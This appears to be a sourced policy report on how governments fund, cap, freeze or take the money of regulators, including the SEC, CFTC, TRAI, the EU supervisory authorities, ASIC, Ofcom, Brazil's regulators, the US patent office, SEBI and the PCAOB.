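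The other obvious explanation for the fall in enforcement is the SEC's leadership. Atkins wants the agency to concentrate on ordinary fraud and does not regard the number of cases as the best measure of success. His enforcement director, David Woodcock, has said he is comfortable with current staffing. Officials in their position would be unlikely to say otherwise, but it would be odd to blame the budget alone when the people in charge say they are content with fewer cases. These annual totals can't separate the effects of resources and priorities, because both changed in 2025.

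The SEC spent $694 million on enforcement in 2025 and expected to spend 13% less in 2026, or $607 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). It expected this drop even though Congress gave it the full operating budget it had asked for that year.

### The CFTC's missing fees

The CFTC depends more on taxpayers than the SEC does, because no industry fee offsets its appropriation. Congress gave it $365 million for each of fiscal 2025 and 2026. The President had asked for $410 million for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). House appropriators had wanted to cut the CFTC to $335 million.

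The main argument against fees is that they would make hedging more expensive. A wheat farmer can use a futures contract to fix a price before the harvest, and a fee on the contract would add to the cost. Senator John Boozman, who chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee, opposes fees on derivatives for this reason. The burden is hard to judge without a proposed rate, but it could be small, judging by the SEC's fee of 28 cents on a $10,000 sale. The objection carries extra weight in Congress because the agriculture committees write the laws that govern the CFTC, and in the House its money comes from the agriculture spending bill, so farmers and commodity firms have sympathetic lawmakers at both stages.

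Congress has been more willing to consider fees on cryptocurrency. In January 2026 Boozman's committee advanced a bill that would make the CFTC the main regulator of crypto markets, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers seek to boost CFTC budget to take on crypto oversight* (2026). The bill would authorise an extra $150 million for the agency and let it collect annual and volume-based fees from the crypto exchanges, brokers, dealers and custodians that must register with it. Boozman's spokesperson stressed that the bill would keep these fees separate from derivatives.

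A levy is probably easiest to introduce when a regulatory regime is new. Newly regulated firms are not used to free supervision, and some of them want the legal certainty that comes with registration. Established futures traders would have to start paying for supervision they already get for free.

But attaching a levy to a big, contested bill also makes the levy depend on that bill passing. As of 7 October 2026, Congress had still not passed the crypto legislation, and Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, was moving ahead with crypto rules under his existing powers (Daodu, 2026, *CFTC Chairman Expresses Disappointment with Congress While Advancing Crypto Regulations*). Selig can take on some of the new work without Congress, but he needs Congress to create the fees to pay for it.

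In April 2026, a Democratic member of the House told CFTC chairman Selig that the agency's staff had fallen by 20% since the end of fiscal 2024. Selig replied that the CFTC was working better than ever and credited a smaller government and new technology, according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. He also said that the 650 full-time positions in his 2027 budget request, only 14 more than the CFTC had, would be enough. As at the SEC, staff numbers fell while the appropriation stayed flat.

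Comparing the two agencies also gives a small test of whether offsetting fees discourage cuts. Cutting the SEC saves taxpayers little because fees offset its budget, unlike the CFTC's. For fiscal 2026, House appropriators proposed cutting the CFTC by about 8% and the SEC's operating budget by about 5%, but the final law cut neither. The smaller proposed cut to the SEC fits the idea that fees discourage cuts, but one year's proposals are weak evidence. They do show that fees covering a regulator's whole cost don't stop legislators from trying to shrink it.

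### Bank regulators and the 2025 shutdown

The yearly vote set market regulators apart from bank regulators most visibly in autumn 2025. Congress had not passed a budget by the end of September, so funding for much of the government lapsed until 12 November. It lapsed again for a few days from the end of January 2026. The SEC and the CFTC lost their authority to spend and had to stop most of their normal work. In 2011, when a shutdown was days away, the SEC expected to suspend many operations, including registering and examining investment advisers.

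The Congressional Research Service notes that many financial regulators get their money outside the appropriations process. These include the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. These bank regulators still had money during the lapse, so they stayed open and avoided six weeks of disruption. Their funding did not depend on the dispute, which had little to do with them. The difference did not reflect a decision to punish the SEC or reward the OCC.

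The SEC's fees did not help, because the agency could not spend them on general operations without an appropriation. The reserve fund would have been an exception, but Congress had abolished it three months earlier. Even if the fund had survived, the $56 million it had available in 2024 would have covered only about ten days of the SEC's normal spending.

Long-run budget growth is a less useful comparison. The SEC's budget was about 92% higher in fiscal 2026 than in 2010, without adjusting for inflation, so it had still not quite doubled 11 years after Dodd-Frank's target date. Comparing this growth with the FDIC's would not show much about political protection, because the FDIC hires extra staff to close failed banks, so its costs jump in a banking crisis and fall afterwards, whatever Congress thinks of it. The SEC's workload depends more on the number of firms, trading volume and the new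 duties Congress gives it.

Bank regulators may also have gained self-funding because they already had strong support. Banks benefit from deposit insurance and from the public's belief that somebody is checking their books, so they have some reason to want a supervisor that stays open. Companies under investigation by the SEC have less reason to want a well-funded one. If bank regulators have had an easier time in Congress, some of the credit should go to this support rather than to self-funding. The shutdown is better evidence than budget growth because the legal rule that determined which agencies closed depended on how they were funded, regardless of how much support they had.

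Congress also has some control over bank regulators' spending. It sets the budget of the FDIC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, although the FDIC provides the money. In June 2025 the Senate Banking Committee's *One Big Beautiful Bill* proposed to save $1.4 billion by cutting the pay of Federal Reserve employees who do not work on monetary policy to 70% of FDIC pay. The final law left out this proposal, but it greatly lowered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap and ended the SEC's reserve.

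## What happened when governments outside the United States refused?

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked for a share of telecom companies' licence fees in 2004 and was still asking in 2025. European Union legislators rejected industry funding for three financial supervisors in 2019. Australia cut its corporate regulator's budget in 2014, then agreed to make industry fund the regulator from 2017. Documenting these refusals is much easier than showing that they damaged anyone's work.

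### A request for 0.05% of revenue

In November 2004, TRAI asked the Indian government for 0.05% of the revenue of the companies it regulated. It put that revenue at about Rs 55,000 crore a year for telecoms and Rs 15,000 crore for cable, according to Rediff's *TRAI wants licence fee pie* (2004). A crore is ten million, so TRAI wanted 350 million rupees a year:

0.05% × (Rs 55,000 crore + Rs 15,000 crore) = Rs 27.5 crore + Rs 7.5 crore = Rs 35 crore

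TRAI said this would pay its running costs and leave money for capital spending. Its government grant of Rs 10 crore a year barely covered its costs, according to domain-b's *FM turns down TRAI plea for independent funding* (2005). The new arrangement would have more than tripled its income.

The companies would not have paid any more than before, because TRAI wanted a share of the annual licence fee they already paid the government. This gave the industry little reason to object, but the finance ministry would have been about Rs 25 crore a year worse off, even after saving the Rs 10 crore grant. Congress faced the same trade-off in 2010, when the SEC asked to keep fees that had been going to the US Treasury.

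TRAI argued that other Indian regulators, including the securities regulator SEBI, already relied on fees. It also had its own reason to want independence from the government, which both funded it and owned two of the telecom companies it regulated, BSNL and MTNL. The grant came through the government's telecoms department, according to *Trai looks at telcos, cable ops for funding*, a report by Indiantelevision.com. A senior official at the broadcasting ministry told the site that the request was a surprise, which suggests that TRAI had done little to win over ministries before going public.

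In December 2004, Shakeel Ahmad, a junior communications minister, told the lower house of parliament that the government was examining the proposal, as Business Standard reported. By early April 2005, the finance minister, P. Chidambaram, had rejected it. domain-b reported the decision without giving his reason.

Lost revenue alone seems a weak reason for the finance ministry to refuse, because Rs 25 crore is less than 0.4% of the Rs 6,500 crore in non-tax revenue it was counting on from telecoms that year. Revenue may still have played a part. The ministry also turned down a separate TRAI proposal to lower the licence fee itself, and Business Standard's *Finance ministry nixes Trai plan citing loss to exchequer* quotes an official explaining that the government "can't go on reducing the licence fee forever". Other possible reasons, both guesses, are that the ministry worried about other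 regulators making the same request or wanted to keep some control over TRAI.

### Would the money have reached TRAI?

Another Indian levy suggests that winning the argument in 2005 might not have been enough. Telecom companies also had to pay into a fund that subsidised phone services in places such as villages. The law reserved the fund for this purpose, but the money first went into the government's main account and reached the fund only when Parliament voted to release it.

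*Demands for Grants (2005-2006)* (2005), a parliamentary report by the Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Information Technology, compares what the government collected with what it released. The collection figure for 2004–05 is an estimate made near the end of the year.

| Financial year | Collected (Rs crore) | Released (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 1,654 | 300 |
| 2003–04 | 2,143 | 200 |
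| 2004–05 | 2,900 | 1,200 |

Over the three years, the fund received about a quarter of what companies had paid for it. The Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Information Technology asked the government to look at sending the levy straight to the fund. In August 2005 the government replied that this would need a change in the law, which it would consider only if the fund did not get enough money. It also said that the existing system had supplied the money required, according to the committee's *Twenty-Seventh Report* (2005). This last claim is hard to accept, because the telecoms department had asked for Rs 5,000 crore for 2005–06 and the finance ministry had provided Rs 1,200 crore.

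If the government had given TRAI its 0.05% by the same route, TRAI would still have needed a vote every year to release the money. It would have had a stronger moral claim to a particular sum, but the villages also had such a claim. The share would have been safer than a grant only if it had gone directly into TRAI's own account. TRAI's founding law already provided for an account that could receive both fees and grants.

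### Twenty years on grants

In 2005, domain-b reported that 40 of TRAI's 150 executive posts were vacant and that its salaries were very low. In the same month, the parliamentary committee concluded that TRAI was "not entirely fulfilling the responsibility of an effective Regulator" and needed strengthening. TRAI had only about 140 staff and relied on outside consultants for studies, which the World Bank had helped pay for until the end of 2004.

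These problems existed before or at about the time Chidambaram refused, so the refusal did not cause them. Rs 35 crore a year might have fixed some of them, but TRAI would still have needed permission to raise pay if the government kept control of its staffing.

The government defended TRAI's record in its reply to the Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Information Technology. In the year to March 2005, the cheapest local mobile calls for customers on monthly contracts fell from Rs 1.90 to Rs 1.20 a minute, and by May the country had more than 102 million telephone subscribers. The government funds TRAI, so it is not a neutral judge, and competition would have pushed prices down anyway. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that a small grant had stopped TRAI from opening up the market. In its reply, the government mentioned possible amendments to TRAI's founding law but did not offer independent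 funding.

The government still funds TRAI entirely through grants that Parliament has to approve, according to TRAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). TRAI spent Rs 109.09 crore in 2024-25, about eleven times its grant in 2005. India had almost twelve times as many telephone subscribers, so TRAI's funding was about one rupee per subscriber in both years. Prices have risen a lot since 2005, so TRAI now has much less to spend per subscriber in real terms. But a regulator does not need twice the staff to oversee twice the customers, and two figures twenty years apart would not show a year of low funding in between.

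TRAI still had vacancies in March 2025, when 40 of the 237 posts at its headquarters (17%) were empty. The 2005 vacancy rate of 27% covered only executive posts, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

TRAI still wants "a minor portion" of the licence fees and says it would then need no grant. Much of its argument is now about hiring. It says SEBI, the insurance regulator and the central bank can recruit from outside government and set their own terms of employment. TRAI began with staff on loan from government departments, usually for two or three years, and still recruits some of its staff this way. When it wants to create posts, the telecoms department has to seek the finance ministry's approval.

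Fee income would not automatically solve this problem, because the government could let TRAI keep part of the licence fee and still decide how many people it may employ. It could also leave TRAI on a grant and let it hire freely. TRAI has an interest in gaining control of its funding and hiring together, so its complaint is better evidence of what it wants than of any harm to the public from the grant. Showing that the refusal did harm would require examples of investigations or quality checks that TRAI dropped for lack of money, and the budget and vacancy figures do not provide any.

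### The EU's financial supervisors

The EU has three authorities that write detailed financial rules and coordinate national regulators. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers markets. The EU budget supplied 40% of their core funding, and national regulators supplied the other 60%.

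In 2017 the European Commission proposed that the financial industry help fund the authorities. The Commission argued, according to EU Monitor, that the existing funding arrangements were constraining the authorities and would continue to, because member states might be unwilling to pay more. Like Schapiro at the SEC, the Commission was concerned about slow budget growth. It did not claim that anyone was trying to cut the authorities' budgets.

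The Commission also wanted the authorities to do more. It estimated that the full package would require 220 more staff, with 29 at the EBA, 35 at EIOPA and 156 at ESMA, according to a European Parliament summary. The 40/60 split would continue until the Commission adopted a delegated act setting out some of the details of the industry's annual contributions. The later court dispute over the fee on large platforms centred on a delegated act, so the financial levy might also have led to years of litigation.

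The European Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a deal on 21 March 2019, and both rejected the industry contributions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reach agreement on reform*. The deal kept the existing sources of money and allowed member states to make additional voluntary payments. Agence Europe reported no reason for the rejection.

The levy may have failed because national governments did not want the authorities to become more independent. In *European supervisory authorities trilog conclusion*, Sven Giegold, who negotiated for the Greens in the Parliament, blamed governments, including Germany's, for blocking an overhaul of how the authorities were run, and described funding as a sensitive issue. The Council resisted a plan for independent executive boards, and a national regulator that pays for an authority has some reason to want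 a say in its decisions. But the Parliament supported the independent boards and still rejected the levy, so a wish for national control cannot fully explain the outcome. Many financial firms already pay a national regulator, and members of the Parliament may have disliked charging them twice.

The EU later imposed an industry fee on large platforms, so it was not opposed to such fees in principle. That fee came with a new system that had no established funders, whereas the financial levy would have changed an existing system and applied to a whole industry. As with the proposed US fees on crypto firms, it was probably easier to introduce a fee as part of a new system.

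The 2019 deal removed much of the work that people in the 220 posts would have done, so the refusal alone does not account for the loss of those posts. ESMA gained direct supervision of only some financial benchmarks and data-reporting firms, far less than the Commission had proposed. The authorities lost a possible new source of money and many of their planned new duties in the same negotiation.

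The EBA is the most likely place to find a shortage. It gained new work against money laundering, including collecting information from national authorities and assessing risks, but no industry money to pay for it. Even there, no measured effect on supervision can be attributed to the refusal rather than to the rest of the deal. One test would be to compare the posts the EBA requested for the new work with the posts it got, and then look for tasks it delayed or abandoned. That would be better evidence than a complaint from the EBA about its resources, since most public bodies could use more staff.

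### Australia cuts first and charges industry later

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) oversees companies, financial services and markets. It had told a government inquiry that it favoured a "user-pays" model before the May 2014 budget cut its funding by A$120.1 million over five years, according to Money Management's *ASIC hit by funding cut* (2014). The government had not formally refused the idea, but its first step was to cut ASIC's funding.

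The figures below come from Sanyal's *Corporate regulation*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament. They cover the cash that ASIC received, or expected to receive, from the government for its operating expenses.

| Financial year | Operating cash (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 363.8 |
| 2013–14 | 373.2 |
| 2014–15 | 325.1 |
| Planned yearly average after that | 305.2 |

ASIC's operating cash fell by $48.1 million, or 13%, in one year, and the government planned for it to settle 18% below its 2013–14 level. InvestorDaily reported that the new cut took $26 million that year. The rest of the fall presumably came from earlier savings or from programmes that were ending. The government expected ASIC's average staffing to fall by about 12%, from 1,782 to 1,573.

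Officially, the cut would help repair the budget and pay for the new government's priorities. Steven Ciobo, a junior minister, justified it differently. Australian media quoted him as saying there was scope for the financial industry "to self-regulate more". He suggested this even though a Senate committee was already investigating ASIC's performance after several financial collapses and cases of deceptive financial advice.

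In the same budget, the government planned to raise industry's share of the costs of AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, from about 53% to 100% by 2017–18. Sanyal put the extra revenue at $79.1 million over four years. The government also planned to stop charging AUSTRAC's 3,638 smallest firms, leaving about 1,029 larger ones to pay. Ministers therefore had two ways to save public money, and in 2014 they chose to cut ASIC's funding and to shift AUSTRAC's costs to industry.

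The case for making industry pay for ASIC grew stronger over the next two years. The Senate inquiry and a review of the financial system recommended it, and the Treasury consulted on a plan in August 2015. The 2016 budget then gave ASIC an extra $121.4 million. According to a later parliamentary briefing by Swoboda, the government would recover this money by increasing levies that another regulator already collected from financial firms.

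In cash terms, the new money was slightly more than the whole five-year cut, but it arrived two years later and did not simply restore what ASIC had lost. According to the Australian Government (2017), the package was meant to improve ASIC's data analysis and surveillance and to support more active enforcement.

The increase came before the permanent levy, which started on 1 July 2017, so the timing weakens the claim that industry funding rescued ASIC. The government first decided it wanted a stronger regulator, and used an existing levy to avoid paying for one out of taxes. Industry money made the decision cheaper for the government and perhaps easier, but the government could have left ASIC's budget at the lower level and charged firms for that smaller amount.

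Kelly O'Dwyer, the minister responsible, presented the change mainly as fair. According to Money Management's *Parliament introduces ASIC funding model*, she said the firms that created the need for regulation should pay for it, because taxpayers too often bore the costs of financial misconduct. The government also promised that ASIC would publish its spending and explain its priorities. O'Dwyer did not argue that the change would protect ASIC from future cuts.

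The new system divided ASIC's regulatory costs among about 50 groups of firms. The levies were due to raise $240 million for 2017–18, according to Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm that advised clients on the change. Swoboda could not find a clear figure in the 2016 budget papers for the industry's contribution from 2017–18. The $240 million is not comparable with the figures in the table above, because it is a forecast of what firms would pay and the table shows what ASIC had to spend. Taxpayers might also continue to fund some activities, such as financial education. The forecast therefore does not show whether ASIC's budget had returned to the $373.2 million of 2013–14.

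The effect of the 2014 cut on enforcement is also uncertain. Sanyal warned that it might force ASIC to be more selective about which cases it investigated and prosecuted. This was a reasonable prediction given the expected 12% fall in staff, but neither the prediction nor the staffing estimate measures how many cases ASIC dropped.

ASIC could not bill firms until it knew what it had spent, so the first invoices were not due until early 2019, about six months after the end of the first year. Unless ASIC had large reserves, the government had to pay ASIC's staff in the meantime, and so kept some control over the money even though industry would eventually repay it.

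If the government cut the part of ASIC's budget that firms pay for, the savings would go to the firms, as with the SEC's fees. A treasurer could therefore no longer sensibly defend a repeat of the 2014 cut as budget repair. A minister who thought the industry should regulate itself could still make the same cut, and the firms would have a financial reason to support it.

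## How do governments cap, freeze or take money raised for a regulator?

A regulator can lose the use of its levy money even if the government doesn't repeal the levy. British ministers limit how much Ofcom may spend, and Brazil's government blocks part of its regulators' spending in the middle of the year. For about two decades, the US Congress repeatedly stopped the patent office from spending some of its fees. India passed a law in 2019 to take most of its securities regulator's surplus. In 2026, the US audit regulator's budget shrank after pressure from the SEC, which has to approve that budget.

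### Ofcom's spending cap

Ofcom's board approves a yearly budget within a cap set in the Spending Review, where the UK Treasury decides departments' budgets for several years at a time. The latest review, the UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), fixed day-to-day spending up to 2028–29.

Governments limit what regulators can spend from industry levies mainly because of how public accounts work. Statisticians generally treat a compulsory levy as a tax and a public regulator as part of government. If Ofcom spends another £10 million and charges firms another £10 million, public borrowing stays the same, but total spending and total taxation both rise by £10 million. A government that has promised to hold down either total therefore has a reason to control Ofcom's budget.

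There are stronger reasons for a cap than bookkeeping. Firms can't switch to a cheaper regulator, so competition doesn't limit what Ofcom charges, and some of the cost probably reaches phone and broadband customers. Without a cap, ministers could also move ordinary public work into a regulator and make an industry pay for it, which would let them spend more than they had promised. None of these reasons depends on wanting a weak Ofcom, though a minister who did want one could use the same cap to weaken it.

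Recent ministers have mostly raised the cap on Ofcom's budget. The budget grew from £213.5 million in 2024–25 to £227.6 million in 2025–26, and Ofcom attributes the original increase for 2025–26 to a higher cap, which allowed for preparatory work on new duties. Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, its online safety budget rose by 75%, from £41.6 million to £72.6 million. The budget for its core duties, such as telecoms and broadcasting, rose by only 3%, from £139.1 million to £143.8 million.

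Ofcom's core fees have been largely flat in cash terms for a decade. UK consumer prices rose by more than a third over that time, so the fees have lost about a quarter of their real value. Ofcom presents this as good value for money, and it may be, since some of the work has presumably become cheaper to do. But it may also be a gradual budget cut that looks like efficiency. It is impossible to tell from the figures alone, because they do not show what Ofcom would have spent without a cap.

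A cap can also lead to faster cuts. After the 2010 Spending Review, when the government was reducing most public budgets, Ofcom planned to cut its own by about 28% in real terms over four years. Its industry fees did not exempt it from these wider cuts.

Who saves money from a lower cap depends on who funds the work. If Ofcom underspends on telecoms, it returns the surplus by charging telecoms firms less over the next two years, so the Treasury gains nothing. The industry fee for online safety has not started, so Ofcom pays for that work from radio licence income that would otherwise go to the government. In 2025–26 it collected £520.4 million in licence fees, penalties and similar payments and kept £155.1 million. A cut to online safety would therefore benefit the Treasury now, but most of the benefit would go to firms once they start paying the fee.

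The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) found that regulators able to raise their own revenue have more autonomy, and recommended that the government grant this power where necessary. This advice is reasonable but incomplete. Ofcom can already charge firms, but it would gain little from charging them more unless ministers also raised its spending cap.

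### Freezes in Brazil

ANEEL, Brazil's electricity regulator, gets its money from an annual charge that Congress created in 1996. Generators, transmission companies and distributors already paid it, and a 2025 law added electricity traders, according to Agência iNFRA's *MME coloca em consulta publica Taxa de Fiscalizacao dos Servicos de Energia* (2026). The charge is proportional to the size of the business, and a 2013 law set the rate at 0.4% of the yearly economic benefit a company gets from its right to operate.

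That makes the charge a fixed-share levy. The table gives the 2026 sums in Brazilian reais (R$). The first three figures are from ANEEL, and the last is from Correio Braziliense's *Corte de verbas pressiona agências reguladoras e ameaça fiscalização* (2026).

| ANEEL in 2026 | R$ million |
|---|---|
| Expected income from the charge | 1,440.8 |
| Budget that ANEEL asked for | 533.2 |
| Ceiling that it received for the draft budget | 404.5 |
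| Amount frozen in May | 34.3 |

ANEEL could plan to spend about R$28 of every R$100 that electricity companies were due to pay. The spending ceiling was R$128.7 million below ANEEL's request, nearly four times the amount that the government later froze, but it attracted less attention than the freeze. Most of the reduction fell on discretionary spending, such as travel, contracts and computers, for which ANEEL was offered 45% less than it requested. Regulators often ask for more than they expect to get, so not all of the gap between the request and the ceiling represents harm.

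Under Brazil's Fiscal Responsibility Law, the government compares its revenue and spending forecasts with its target for the budget balance every two months. If it expects to miss the target, it can freeze spending by issuing a decree that limits how much public bodies may commit to spend. The unspent levy money stays with the government and improves the balance. Under cost recovery, a freeze would eventually lower the levy as well, so the gain would be temporary. ANEEL's charge stays at the same rate, which makes freezing its spending more attractive.

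On 29 May 2026, Decree 12.990 froze about 18% of what Brazil's federal regulators could spend, or roughly R$300 million, as part of a R$22.1 billion restriction across the government. Correio Braziliense put the road transport regulator's loss for the year at about R$57 million and the aviation regulator's at R$24 million. TeleSíntese's *Senado aprova projeto que blinda orçamento das agências reguladoras* (2026) lists Anatel, the telecoms regulator, among those affected. Anatel was affected even though telecoms companies pay inspection charges into a dedicated fund.

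ANEEL expected to carry out fewer inspections because it would have less money for inspectors' travel. Folha de Pernambuco's *Comitê das agências diz que fiscalização da Aneel será afetada* reports that the freeze also threatened inspections that 16 state regulators carry out for ANEEL, and ANEEL's plans for regional offices in the north, northeast and south. The regulators' own committee issued these warnings, which were published within days of the decree and do not show how many inspections ANEEL cancelled.

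Marcos Rogério, the senator who chairs the infrastructure committee, went further at a hearing on 16 June, saying that programmes to monitor fuel quality had stopped and that the mining and water regulators lacked the money even for emergency inspections of dangerous dams. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), also records another senator's claim that mining inspectors in some states had to pool their money to buy fuel for their trips. Rogério belongs to the opposition and was promoting a bill to protect the regulators, so he had a motive to choose the most alarming examples. He also said the regulators' combined budgets had fallen by 25% in real terms over ten years and their staff by 13%, which suggests that a single freeze is only part of the problem.

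The clearest disruption was in aviation. The aviation regulator said the freeze would immediately cut its inspections by about 40%, affecting airlines, flying clubs and repair workshops. The planning ministry then restored R$25 million to the aviation regulator and R$15 million to the waterways regulator, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo recompõe orçamento bloqueado da Anac e da Antaq* (2026). The aviation regulator said this would let it immediately resume all its inspections and aircraft certification. The road transport regulator had already recovered some money from its ministry.

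This quick reversal is reassuring for air passengers, but the restored money was redistributed within the same overall limit, so officials chose which bodies got money back and which had to wait. Folha de Pernambuco mentions no restored money for ANEEL or Anatel. A regulator that may need this kind of favour has a reason to stay on good terms with ministers, even if nobody threatens it.

### Attempts to stop the freezes

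Brazil's Congress had tried to bar freezes on regulators by adding a clause to the 2026 budget guidelines, the law that sets the rules for that year's budget. TNOnline's *Agências reguladoras reagem a bloqueio de R$ 22 bi* reports that President Lula vetoed the clause because he was struggling to meet the fiscal target. In February 2026, three months before the May decree, the federal audit court ordered the government to give sound technical reasons for any freeze on the regulators and to plan for their financial autonomy, according to Rogério.

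The bill at the June hearing would change the Fiscal Responsibility Law. Its first version protected only spending that regulators paid for from their own revenue, inspection charges or dedicated funds. Rogério extended it to all their spending, because many of them have little income of their own. This was fairer to poorer regulators but weakened the argument that the government should leave the money alone because industry had paid it to fund regulation. The Senate passed the bill, which covers 12 regulators, the same day by 51 votes to 17 and sent it to the lower house, according to Senado Federal's *Aprovado projeto que impede bloqueio de gastos de agências reguladoras* (2026).

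The finance ministry objects that freezes are one of its main tools for meeting the fiscal target when revenue falls short, as another senator explained at the hearing. Each body Congress exempts means larger cuts for the others. The objection is fair in general, but R$300 million was only about 1.4% of the May restriction, so exempting the regulators would have added little to other cuts.

Congress has since made freezes easier. The government's economic team had believed it could freeze spending only to reach the bottom of the target range, but a law that Lula signed on 24 November 2026 lets it freeze enough to reach the middle from 2027. For that year, the bottom is a surplus of R$36.6 billion and the middle is R$73.2 billion, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Lula sanciona pacote fiscal* (2026). The exemptions reported in Rondônia Dinâmica's *Câmara aprova ajuste fiscal sem alterações;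 projeto segue para sanção* (2026) include debt payments and some science spending but not regulators. Congress could try again to protect regulators through the yearly budget guidelines, which can add exemptions, but the president could veto the clause again.

The latest decree, from 30 November, holds back R$12.6 billion across the government, according to TNOnline's *Governo detalha contenção de R$ 12,6 bilhões no Orçamento de 2026* (2026), which gives no figure for regulators alone. The decree also lifted a separate limit on how quickly public bodies could spend during the year. That helps, but a regulator can't easily catch up in December on inspections it should have carried out in July.

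### Patent fees in the United States

The US Patent and Trademark Office, which examines inventions rather than policing an industry, has had the same funding problem. Since the early 1990s, patent and trademark applicants have paid for nearly all its work, but Congress still decided each year how much of the money the office could spend. When fees exceeded that limit, the office had to leave the excess unspent, and the money in effect helped pay for the rest of the government.

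Congress could do this without a special law, by appropriating less than the office collected in fees. In fiscal 2011, the office collected about $209 million more than it was allowed to spend, while more than 700,000 patent applications were waiting for a first examination. Applicants were therefore paying for work that the office could not use their money to do, although more money would not have cleared the backlog immediately, because examiners take time to recruit and train. Estimates of the total withheld since the early 1990s range from about $800 million to $1 billion.

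The America Invents Act, the patent reform of September 2011, was supposed to stop Congress from diverting the patent office's fees. The Senate's first version would have let the office keep its fees in a revolving fund and spend them without an annual appropriation. Leaders of the House committees that control spending objected to losing that power. The final law instead created a reserve fund for fees above the yearly appropriation. Only the patent office can use this money, but Congress must still release it through an appropriations act.

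The reform ring-fenced the excess fees but did not give the office authority to spend them. This was an improvement, because a later Congress could no longer spend the surplus on something else, and legislators have since generally tried to let the office use what it collects. But when automatic cuts across the federal government took effect in 2013, the office still lost the use of about $148 million in fees, even though taxpayers did not fund it and so saved nothing from the cut.

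Two years after a patent reform meant to solve the problem, the result was much like Brazil's freeze. A general fiscal rule applied to all spending by default, and the reform's drafters had not exempted the office from it.

### The surplus at India's securities regulator

SEBI, the regulator that TRAI had cited as a model, collects fees from brokers, funds and companies that raise money on the stock market. For years it kept the fees in its own general fund and built up a large surplus.

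The government used its 2019 budget legislation, the Finance (No. 2) Act, to claim most of any future surplus. The Act provides for SEBI to put 25% of each year's surplus into a reserve fund and hand the rest to the government's main account. The reserve can't exceed SEBI's total spending over the previous two years. If SEBI had an income of Rs 500 crore and spent Rs 400 crore, the division would be:

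surplus = Rs 500 crore − Rs 400 crore = Rs 100 crore

reserve = 25% × Rs 100 crore = Rs 25 crore

government's share = Rs 100 crore − Rs 25 crore = Rs 75 crore

Once the reserve reached its limit, the government would get the whole surplus. The Act also required SEBI to get the government's approval for capital spending, such as buildings and computer systems. This could matter more than the surplus, because a minister could delay a new market surveillance system even if SEBI had enough money to buy it.

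Ajay Tyagi, SEBI's chairman at the time, objected that the change would damage the regulator's autonomy. The government's best argument was that a public body should not accumulate money indefinitely, but that mainly supports lowering SEBI's fees. Under the 2019 formula, the investors and companies that overpaid would get nothing back, and the finance ministry would have a reason to prefer high fees.

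It isn't clear how much, if anything, SEBI has handed over under this rule, so the Act is better evidence that a surplus can be taken than that SEBI has been harmed. A reserve worth two years' spending would also be generous by the standards of the OECD's survey. SEBI could protect most of its income by keeping its fees close to its costs, although it would then build its reserve more slowly.

Brazil recently took a similar step with a November 2026 law that lets the government use up to 40% of the previous year's unspent balances in public funds to meet constitutional obligations. *Horas após aprovação na Câmara, Lula sanciona ajuste fiscal* (Último Segundo, 2026) lists health, education and public security among the areas the law protects, but does not list telecoms regulation. If the law applies to the telecoms inspection fund, the government could freeze part of the fund's money in one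 year and take some of the unspent balance in the next.

### The SEC's approval of the audit regulator's budget

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, and it charges listed companies and securities brokers an "accounting support fee". The PCAOB does not need an appropriation, but the SEC has to approve both its budget and the fee.

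In December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) adopted a budget of $362.1 million for 2026. This was $37.6 million, or 9.4%, less than the $399.7 million for 2025, according to Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*. The SEC approved the budget unchanged on 22 January, but Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* attributes the reduction to SEC pressure. The SEC also appoints the board's members, so they had good reason to work out what it would accept before they voted.

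Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called the smaller budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". He also said the fee functions like a tax and called the SEC's oversight a "crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms, as quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). So he was using the budget both to control costs and to change what the board does. The SEC's approval power works the same way whether this is seen as legitimate supervision, as it would be by someone who thinks the board had become too aggressive, or as a political cut, as it would be by someone who thinks audits are too weak.

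The cuts to board members' pay got the most attention. The chair's salary fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%, which Atkins said would bring them closer to "the ethos of public service", according to CFO Dive. But the board has only five members, so their salaries can account for very little of the $37.6 million cut. Staff costs make up about three-quarters of the budget. The board expected to have 817 employees at the end of 2026, about 5% fewer than the 864 it had a year earlier.

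Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reports that George Botic, the board's acting chair, defended the budget as careful use of other people's money and stressed that it was not a complete reversal. Thomson Reuters also did not consider the reduction major. A 5% smaller staff could probably inspect nearly as many audits if managers protected that work. The number and depth of inspections over the next few years would be a better test than the budget total.

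The fee fell further than the budget, from $375.9 million to $306 million. It will cover about 85% of planned spending, and the rest presumably comes mostly from money left over from earlier years. If so, the board will have to raise the fee or cut spending again once that money runs out. An increase needs the SEC's approval too, and companies used to the lower fee will probably oppose it.

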